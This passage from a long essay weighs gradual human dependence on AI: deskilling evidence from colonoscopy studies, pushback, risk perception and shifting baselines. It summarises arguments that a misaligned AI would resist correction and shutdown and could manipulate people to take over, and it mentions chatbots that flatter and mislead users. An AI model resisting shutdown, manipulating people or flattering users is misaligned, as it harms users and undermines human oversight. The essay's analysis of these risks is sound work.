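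Orben's examples mostly concern children's leisure, and an adult's work may be different. Her article also contains one of the best arguments for taking the alarm seriously. She quotes David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted consequences become apparent, society has adjusted to it so thoroughly that control is "very difficult, expensive and slow". She concludes that policymakers may have to gamble before good evidence exists, so her article is a poor reason to wait and see.

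### Whether people would fight back

A sceptic can also accept that the danger is real but deny that people would put up with it. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this case at length in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), where he mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh. He argues that in their gradual scenarios the public looks on while society slides towards catastrophe. He complains that the scenarios include only positive feedback, in which one harm makes another worse, and leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. If people lose their jobs to automation, for example, they may strike or vote for a party that promises to restrict it.

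He lists several mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is that people act on what they believe, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if the public blames AI for a wave of redundancies, the political effect is much the same even if bad management caused them.

Shared beliefs can then turn into organised action. Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. He thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI may organise better than earlier workers did, because many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", whom it has displaced.

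The same psychology could lead people to either side. Someone attached to an AI companion may defend it, while someone who sees their freedom as threatened may feel *reactance*, the urge to win it back, and turn against AI altogether.

An early decision by an institution can fix a technology's path for a very long time, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of railway tracks. Jedlička doubts that the European Union, China and the United States would all lose control in the same way, because their laws and economies are so different. These differences count against Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment could be global and permanent.

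Jedlička's most original idea is the *social singularity*. The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold beyond which machines improve so quickly that they transform the world. The social singularity is the upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold. It occurs when their reactions become strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it. It could come well before the machines are capable of much, and could even prevent the technological singularity. A forecast of disempowerment might therefore turn out to be wrong because it frightened people into action.

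The criticism is partly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's zigzag line allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect automated security forces to defeat it. Jedlička's historical cases don't refute this expectation, since the Luddites faced an army made up of people, and he concedes that the direct impact of their revolt was often short-lived. Two of his own mechanisms could also deepen dependence, because lock-in makes a bad arrangement harder to leave and attachment leads people to defend it.

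Jedlička is careful not to claim too much. He warns against survivorship bias, since societies having often escaped technological traps does not guarantee that they will escape this one. He accepts that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. But he rejects the assumption that the whole process would go smoothly, and the history of industrialisation supports him on that point.

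People also have to notice a loss before they can resist it. A clerk who loses her job to a chatbot notices at once and may join a union. A colleague who keeps her job but slowly forgets how to write sees no threat to her freedom, so she has no reason to resist. Jedlička's mechanisms should therefore work much better against redundancies and surveillance than against deskilling.

The argument from panics is also in tension with the argument from pushback. A social singularity depends on many people taking warnings about AI seriously. If the sceptics persuaded everyone that the alarm was just another panic, there would be much less pushback.

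### What happened to the endoscopists

Some evidence of deskilling is more than anecdotal. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

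Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were part of a larger trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could compare how 19 doctors performed without AI before it was introduced and on the later days when it was off.

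In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations, or 22.4 per cent. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

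According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". But in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

His caution is reasonable because the researchers compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, and the centres changed in other ways between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors who see different patients might find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could happen if those centres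 had an unusually good few months in the first period.

The results from the days when AI was on are also odd, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before the software arrived. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become so inattentive that even AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something like the first, that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

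A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The table gives the results.

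| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark things, more than they had lost an ability.

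The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Even for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval doesn't rule out a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unassisted detection did not decline after doctors began using AI. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, reports that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the danger is greatest while the tool is on, and a test of unassisted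 skill would miss it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and his co-authors have become more cautious since publishing it. In a December 2025 reply to letters, they described their work as generating hypotheses and wrote that new trials should determine whether the effect is real.

### When a lost skill does harm

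In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "deskilling" is often the wrong word. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job and people turn their attention to the rest, they call it *skill reallocation*. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame might spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

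This is the sceptics' most useful idea because researchers can test it. If doctors have reallocated their skill, something else about their work should have improved. Budzyń and colleagues didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have helped test this, but they found that the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before AI and 0.063 after. The doctors may therefore have missed mostly less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to confirm it.

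Whether a lost skill matters also depends on how often the tool makes mistakes and whether anyone could notice them. Calculators get sums wrong so rarely that users don't need to check the answers. Polyp detectors and chatbots do make mistakes, so people still need enough of the old skill to catch them, even if the tools are always available.

Van de Sande and colleagues mention autopilot alongside calculators as a technology that people have learned to trust. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors use aviation as a warning, citing research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. Both can be right, because autopilot flies well most of the time, but pilots most need their manual skill when it can't fly the plane.

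Some skills matter because people need them to learn other things. A nine-year-old who can't multiply will struggle with fractions later, even if she always has a calculator. This may explain why fourth grade was the exception in Hembree and Dessart's review, and it suggests that studies of experienced workers can miss harm to beginners.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Once a month, the letting agency could similarly ask each clerk to answer a few complaints unaided, and mix some drafts containing deliberate mistakes with the chatbot's real ones. If the clerks wrote more slowly but caught the mistakes, and tenants were getting better service than before, the agency would have little to worry about. If they approved a letter promising a refund the tenant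 wasn't owed, the agency would know that its clerks were losing a skill it still needed.

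## The case that sudden and immediate harms should come first

Testing the clerks every month would take time that the letting agency could use for other precautions. It could check whether an AI agent with access to its bank account might make unauthorised payments, or whether the software that scores applicants is turning down people with foreign names. A manager could consider either check more urgent and still accept that the clerks are losing a skill.

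People who rank gradual dependence lower for such reasons mostly belong to two camps, which often argue with each other. Some fear that AI systems could escape human control suddenly and permanently. Others want to deal first with the fraud, discrimination and job losses that are hurting people now.

### Why loss of control might come first

If a sudden catastrophe destroys a society, its slow decline no longer matters. Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem but warns that things could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically", especially if engineers fail to align a superintelligent AI on the first attempt.

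*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning behind this fear. It is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do, a problem often illustrated by King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Whatever its goal, the system can pursue it better if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so it is likely to resist correction. If it is also much better than people at planning and persuasion, they will probably fail to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligent AI does pose such a risk, humanity "likely gets only one chance to get the response right". The letting agency, by contrast, could miss its clerks' decline in March and still act on it in June.

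*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, recommends leaving work on the gradual loss of power until later. It argues that people can study this loss while it happens and respond better than they could today, perhaps with help from more advanced AI. By the time a takeover is apparent, however, it may be too late to respond, and powerful people or AI systems will be fighting any resistance.

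The notes also include a guess that, if engineers succeed in aligning AI, the chance that everyone loses power anyway is about a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own capital and receive the income from AI. This is more reassuring for the owners than for anyone else. A clerk who lost her job and her political influence to a few hundred shareholders would count as a victim of concentrated power, which the lower probability doesn't cover.

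The advice to wait depends on people noticing the problem while they can still fix it. The notes themselves describe a scenario, more convincing than their author had expected, in which people don't notice in time. In it, most people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and they ignore rigorous studies showing that these systems mislead them. They would have little wish to solve the problem by then, even though they would have better tools for doing so.

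### Why present harms might come first

People who put present harms first can point to victims. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible childcare-benefit fraud. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents and demanded money back, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Victims like these can testify, courts can compensate them, and investigators can check whether a change in the software has worked, none of which is possible for a scenario set in 2040.

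Many critics add that talking about distant risks makes it harder to help these people. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In an interview cited by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that focusing on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords took a similar view, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

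Some of them think the distraction is deliberate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses executives of using future threats to shift attention from current harm. It points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then didn't observe it. But the motives of people who emphasize current problems can be questioned too. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, wanted people to concentrate on those problems, and a company that is building more powerful AI has an obvious interest in that.

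Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". They want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how society uses AI now. They list society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure among the present problems that critics consider neglected. So these critics already treat part of gradual dependence as a present harm. Someone who shares their view could want a law to stop the letting agency's supplier from tripling its prices without being interested in whether humanity will lose control of its future.

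### Whether attention is a fixed sum

People who worry about extinction from AI and people who worry about discrimination by it accuse each other of taking attention from their cause. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complaining that "modern small issues" had derailed efforts to prevent that. If attention is fixed, gradual dependence competes with both extinction and discrimination for it, and will often lose.

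Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument as a claim that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for it. They asked whether each effect had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. For example, funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, but they think ChatGPT explains both the rise in funding and the fear of extinction. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although they allow for some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023.

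Both sides cite California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies liable for harm. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who say that such proposals steered American debate towards speculative threats. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems. Both may be right, because legislators and campaigners may have spent many hours on the bill before the veto.

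Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, used to accept the distraction argument but now says, "I was wrong". He thinks campaigners on present harms and those on catastrophic risk have benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which quotes him, agrees that most worries about AI don't compete, but claims that campaigns about present harms have made "safety" a toxic word in Washington. If so, one cause can damage another by association even when there is enough attention for both.

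Campaigns about present harms may also win more support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction haven't mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners could use that finding as easily for emotional dependence on chatbots as for job losses.

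### What Hoes and Gilardi found

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim most directly, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

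Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, except for a control group, which read none. Some read only about AI's existential risks, some only about its immediate risks and some only about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that each group's headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or their impact if they occurred, depending on the study. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. It gives Hoes and Gilardi's adjusted p-values because they preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some striking results will appear by chance.

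| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
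| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading about existential danger made people think AI was more capable of causing it. But regardless of what they had read, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and they rated immediate harms as more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

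Only the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 looks like distraction, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The plausible range for the true effect, calculated from that study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The replication wasn't exact, though, because each person rated one statement per category in Study 2 and every statement in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction is more accurate than their title.

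The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. Even if readers and voters can worry about several things at once, editors have limited space and legislators have limited time, so they still have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for agenda-setting, funding and regulation. Hoes and Gilardi's regressions also cover only one direction, and don't test whether headlines about bias or job losses make people less worried about extinction, which is Yudkowsky's complaint.

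The experiments provide even less evidence about gradual dependence, because no group read headlines devoted to it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) lists four narratives about AI that Gilardi and others had identified earlier: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate societal risks and a balanced view. Gradual dependence isn't among them. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) shows that Kasirzadeh was one of Gilardi's co-authors on that list, so the omission can hardly be due to ignorance of slow risks. Stories about extinction might increase people's worry about dependence, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

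### When dependence makes a sudden failure worse

People who stress slow risk can reply that gradual dependence makes sudden disasters worse. A cyberattack on the chatbot's supplier would do the letting agency far more harm if most of its clerks had already forgotten how to write letters. Kasirzadeh's blackout is destructive for the same reason.

Dependence can also make a sudden disaster harder to prevent. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, answered fears of extinction by asking whether people wouldn't notice and "go about turning these computers off". That would be easy only if people could manage without the computers. A government that discovered a dangerous fault in a widely used AI system would hesitate to shut it down if hospitals and banks couldn't work without it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, one of Kulveit's co-authors argued that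 gradual disempowerment increases the risk of a takeover, and compared it to competitive races between developers.

Researchers disagree about how much dependence increases that risk. Blake Richards and colleagues, whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. If they are right, each job people hand over removes some of their protection. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could get what it needed much earlier by manipulating people and markets. In that case, those jobs never provided much protection, and dependence adds less to the danger.

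The reply also applies to some present harms. An agency that no longer knows how to choose tenants without its scoring software will find it harder to stop using the software when it turns out to discriminate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues for a link in the other direction, that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

But many dangers have little to do with dependence. A pathogen designed with AI would infect people whether or not they relied on AI. A tenant tricked by a cloned voice into sending her deposit to a fraudster would lose the same amount whether or not her letting agency relied on it. Better fallback plans would not help in either case, so people still have to decide which dangers to work on.

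A researcher who spends a year learning to detect deceptive AI can't spend the same year measuring deskilling. The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI among its "core problems" and gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities". Its profile, *Gradual disempowerment*, says that advanced AI might solve the problem by default if people avoid the other risks, and that good solutions may not exist. It still calls the problem potentially very important and argues that more people should study it. Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* faced a similar limit, as they could name only three of 24 risks as their top concerns. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth, but only 20th when specialists rated each risk's severity.

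Some remedies also conflict. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* warns that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to AI that is properly aligned, because people are selfish and often incompetent. Krook sees handing over control as the harm itself, however well the AI behaves. A government could fund research into both views, but it couldn't follow both when deciding whether to let AI run its benefits system.

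Even someone who would rather solve slow problems later needs to measure people's unaided skills before they come to depend on AI. Budzyń and colleagues could look for deskilling among the Polish endoscopists only because they had results from before the AI was introduced. If the letting agency never tests what its clerks can do unaided while they still write their own letters, it will have nothing to compare them with in ten years.

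## Whether people notice slow risks less than sudden ones

Most clerks never take a monthly test, so they have to notice their own decline in daily life early enough to act on it.

Psychologists have studied how much people fear a hazard described to them, and whether people notice a slow change while living through it. A person could judge described hazards well and still miss a slow change. Most of the research is older than chatbots, and the best evidence on slow change concerns the weather.

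### What makes a hazard frightening

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to evaluate 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, home appliances, handguns and nuclear power. Participants who judged risk gave the item they considered least risky a 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a 20 meant twice as risky.

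Participants also rated each item on nine seven-point scales. The first three covered whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether death would come at once or later, and whether the risk was new. The next three covered how well scientists understood it, how well the people exposed to it understood it, and how far skill or care could prevent harm. The last three covered whether it killed people one at a time or many at once, whether people dreaded it "on the level of a gut reaction", and whether a mishap would be fatal.

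Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so Fischhoff and his colleagues could reduce them to two dimensions. A hazard scored high on *dread* if people felt a gut fear of it and thought it catastrophic and probably fatal. It scored high on *unknown* if they thought it new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood. In later studies, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), dread also included a lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.

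Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013 and found that the pattern had lasted. People ranked the hazards in almost the same order, but dread mattered more than before and depended more on whether people had chosen the risk and could control it.

*Rating the Risks*, an article by the original research group, reports that experts' scores for the same list closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while ordinary people's scores followed dread and the chance that a mishap would be fatal. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, whereas the official Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 "prompt" deaths. That comparison is a little unfair to the public, because prompt deaths exclude the cancers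 that would appear years later.

If added to the list, the clerk's chatbot would probably score low on dread, because it is useful and pleasant, she uses it more or less by choice, and nobody expects it to kill her. It would score higher on the unknown dimension because it is new and its effects on her are delayed and uncertain. But dread predicts how risky people think something is, so most people would probably rank the chatbot near the bottom.

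X-rays are the closest comparison on the original list. Like a nuclear accident, they expose people to radiation, and the harm is delayed, but doctors offer them to help patients. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated X-rays 20 and nuclear power 64. In the earlier research, experts rated X-rays as riskier than ordinary people did. So people may well play down a slow harm when it comes from a familiar tool that helps them.

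Delay alone doesn't reassure people, though. They also described the risks of nuclear power as delayed, and still feared it more than almost anything else. Smoking is voluntary and kills slowly, yet the 2013 participants rated it 56, the same as firefighting and higher than motorcycles. They had grown up with decades of medical evidence and public warnings. People can evidently rank a slow, voluntary and familiar danger near the top once they are convinced it is real.

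This makes it hard to accept the popular claim that slow dangers frighten people less. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* illustrates the claim with plane crashes, which people fear more than heart disease although heart disease kills far more of them. But a crash is sudden and also kills many people in one place, so the example can't show which of the two frightens people. The scale that Fischhoff and his colleagues used has the same limit, because it measures whether deaths come singly or in large numbers, not how long the harm takes to build up.

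The studies also asked people to consider "the risk of dying". Roger Kasperson and his co-authors (1988) point out that most people's idea of risk is much broader than probability multiplied by damage, and includes how familiar the risk is and how much they can influence the outcome. Even so, people's ratings of things that might kill them are only an indirect guide to how they would rate losing a skill.

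### Which dangers come to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the *availability heuristic* in 1973. It usually works, since common things are easier to recall, but it fails when an event is memorable for some other reason.

In 1978, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and others asked people how often Americans died from each of 41 causes. Respondents thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, but diseases killed about fifteen times as many. People retell stories of fatal accidents, while most deaths from disease get little attention outside the family.

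Sudden harm from AI is also easier to picture than gradual harm. A reader can picture a fraudster cloning her daughter's voice much more easily than a clerk becoming slightly worse at writing letters, because no particular moment shows the decline.

But availability can also make people more aware of dependence. Many people remember struggling to find their way in an unfamiliar city after their phone died, or have similar memories involving other tools. Most know rogue AI only from films. The availability heuristic is therefore a reason to expect people to overrate sudden AI disasters, but it doesn't follow that they will overlook dependence.

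### A skill that falls 1 per cent a month

Detecting a slow loss requires something to compare the present with. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured decline from there. Fish became scarcer over several careers, but each generation saw only its own part of the loss. This habit of judging change against the recent past is called a *shifting baseline*, and it makes a long decline look normal at each point.

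Suppose the clerk could once write 20 good letters a day without help, and the number falls by 1 per cent a month. The figures are invented.

| Years since the decline began | Letters a day, unaided | Loss since a year earlier | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 17.7 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 15.7 | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 13.9 | 11% | 30% |
| 4 | 12.3 | 11% | 38% |
| 5 | 10.9 | 11% | 45% |

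After five years she has lost nearly half her ability. If she compares herself only with the year before, she sees a loss of 11 per cent each time, or about two letters a day. She could put that down to tiredness or more difficult tenants.

Her younger colleague is in the same position as Pauly's scientists. If he joins in the fifth year and thinks of her as the experienced one, he will assume that a good clerk can do 11 letters a day.

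A real skill might decline less steadily, dropping quickly at first and then levelling off, which would give the clerk a better chance of noticing. But the example also makes the decline easier to notice by assuming she knows her unaided score each year. When she uses the chatbot, she sees only the letters she writes with its help, and those may be getting better.

Chance makes the loss even harder to see. In the Polish colonoscopy study, each doctor performed an average of only about 34 unassisted examinations after AI was introduced. Because the detection rate fell, the average doctor found an adenoma in about eight of these instead of nearly ten. Nobody could distinguish a drop of two cases in three months from chance. Budzyń and his colleagues saw the decline only because they combined the results from all the doctors.

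### How quickly people get used to odd weather

Pauly's idea does not specify how fast a baseline moves. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured this for the weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets from people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those that mentioned the weather in each county each week.

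They then compared counties with different histories. For each county and week of the year, they used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed reference. A week 3 degrees Celsius colder than this reference might be new in one county and routine in another. Residents of both counties should have tweeted about it equally if they judged the weather against the distant past, but those used to such weeks should have tweeted less if they judged it against recent years.

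People judged the weather against that of two to eight years earlier, with the years from two to four counting most. An unusually cold week in a cold season prompted extra tweets about the weather, but this effect disappeared in places where such weeks had occurred for more than five years in a row. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, although Moore and colleagues estimated this less precisely, and the result depended on including only humid places.

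People might have stopped mentioning the weather because it no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues scored the positive and negative words in tweets that weren't about the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, which suggests that the weather lowered people's mood even after they had stopped mentioning it.

The researchers applied the moving standard to 40 simulations of a century with high emissions. In the simulations, the United States became much hotter than it was from 1981 to 2010, but about a quarter of the years were colder than people would have come to expect by then.

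The main weakness is that people can notice something without tweeting about it. A woman may stop posting about hot summers because her friends already know about them, yet still remember that summers were cooler when she was a girl. Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change varied between counties according to how temperatures compared with the moving standard, even after allowing for long-term warming, but they present this as a first look. News coverage may also have influenced what people tweeted about.

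The results show that people got used to unusual winters after commenting on the first one. This supports only part of the claim about dependence, because people may never comment on a skill that declines by 1 per cent a month.

Moore and colleagues suspect that people get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily than to changes in average temperature, because these events are more conspicuous and do more damage. If so, slow and sudden risks would differ in the way worried commentators suppose. But the study's data covered only average temperatures, so the researchers couldn't test this.

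### Thermometers and frozen lakes

A series of experiments came closer to testing this by showing people the same gradual change in two forms. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, recruited 799 Americans online and told them about a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

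Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 among those who saw the lake graph and 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, though they hadn't seen any temperatures.

One possible explanation is that people couldn't see the trend in the dots. Liu and colleagues tested this with another 301 participants by drawing a line through the temperatures for some of them. The lake graph still made more of an impression than the temperature graph with the line.

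Liu and colleagues think the lake graph makes people see a jump. In a second experiment, they asked 398 people whether the pattern in the record had clearly changed at any point. The researchers had built every graph from a constant trend, but 73 per cent of those who saw the lake graph said yes, against 56 per cent of those who saw the temperature graph. Participants who saw a jump also rated the impact of climate change higher, at 7.65 compared with 6.7 for the rest.

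This mistake has a statistical cause. Winter temperatures vary so much from year to year that a small rise looks like more of the same variation. A lake record shows only whether the lake froze, so when a town goes from mostly frozen winters to mostly unfrozen ones, the change looks sudden. Liu and colleagues wrote a computer model that searched for jumps as well as probability theory allows, and it also assigned higher confidence to jumps in the lake records than in the temperature records.

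The result also appeared with records from five real lakes. On average, 247 participants rated the freezing record 7.76 and the temperature record 6.71. Some of the effect may come from feelings about skating. In another test, the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F". These duller labels weakened the effect when the trend was unclear, but made little difference when it was obvious.

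The differences are modest, about one point in ten, and even the people who saw only temperatures gave 6.6. When someone plots a slow change on one page, most people can see it and take it fairly seriously. But participants looked at eighty years of data in about two minutes, whereas in real life people experience one winter at a time. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which many Floridians couldn't detect five years of local warming, and their politics and personal beliefs influenced their sense of risk more than the temperature did.

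The letting agency could apply this finding by recording whether each clerk had written an unaided letter good enough to send, instead of giving her unaided letters an average mark. The average might fall gradually from 82 to 74 without alarming anyone, whereas a manager would find a row of failures harder to ignore. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the published version of the lake study, recommends this kind of presentation to policymakers and teachers as a way to improve communication "while maintaining scientific accuracy". The data would be accurate, but readers would be alarmed partly because they saw a sudden change that never happened.

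### What Claude's users approved of

Evidence about AI itself is thinner. The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written "Gradual Disempowerment".

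The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really her own, or to actions against her values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government is watching her, or a user might let Claude make the decisions in most areas of her life.

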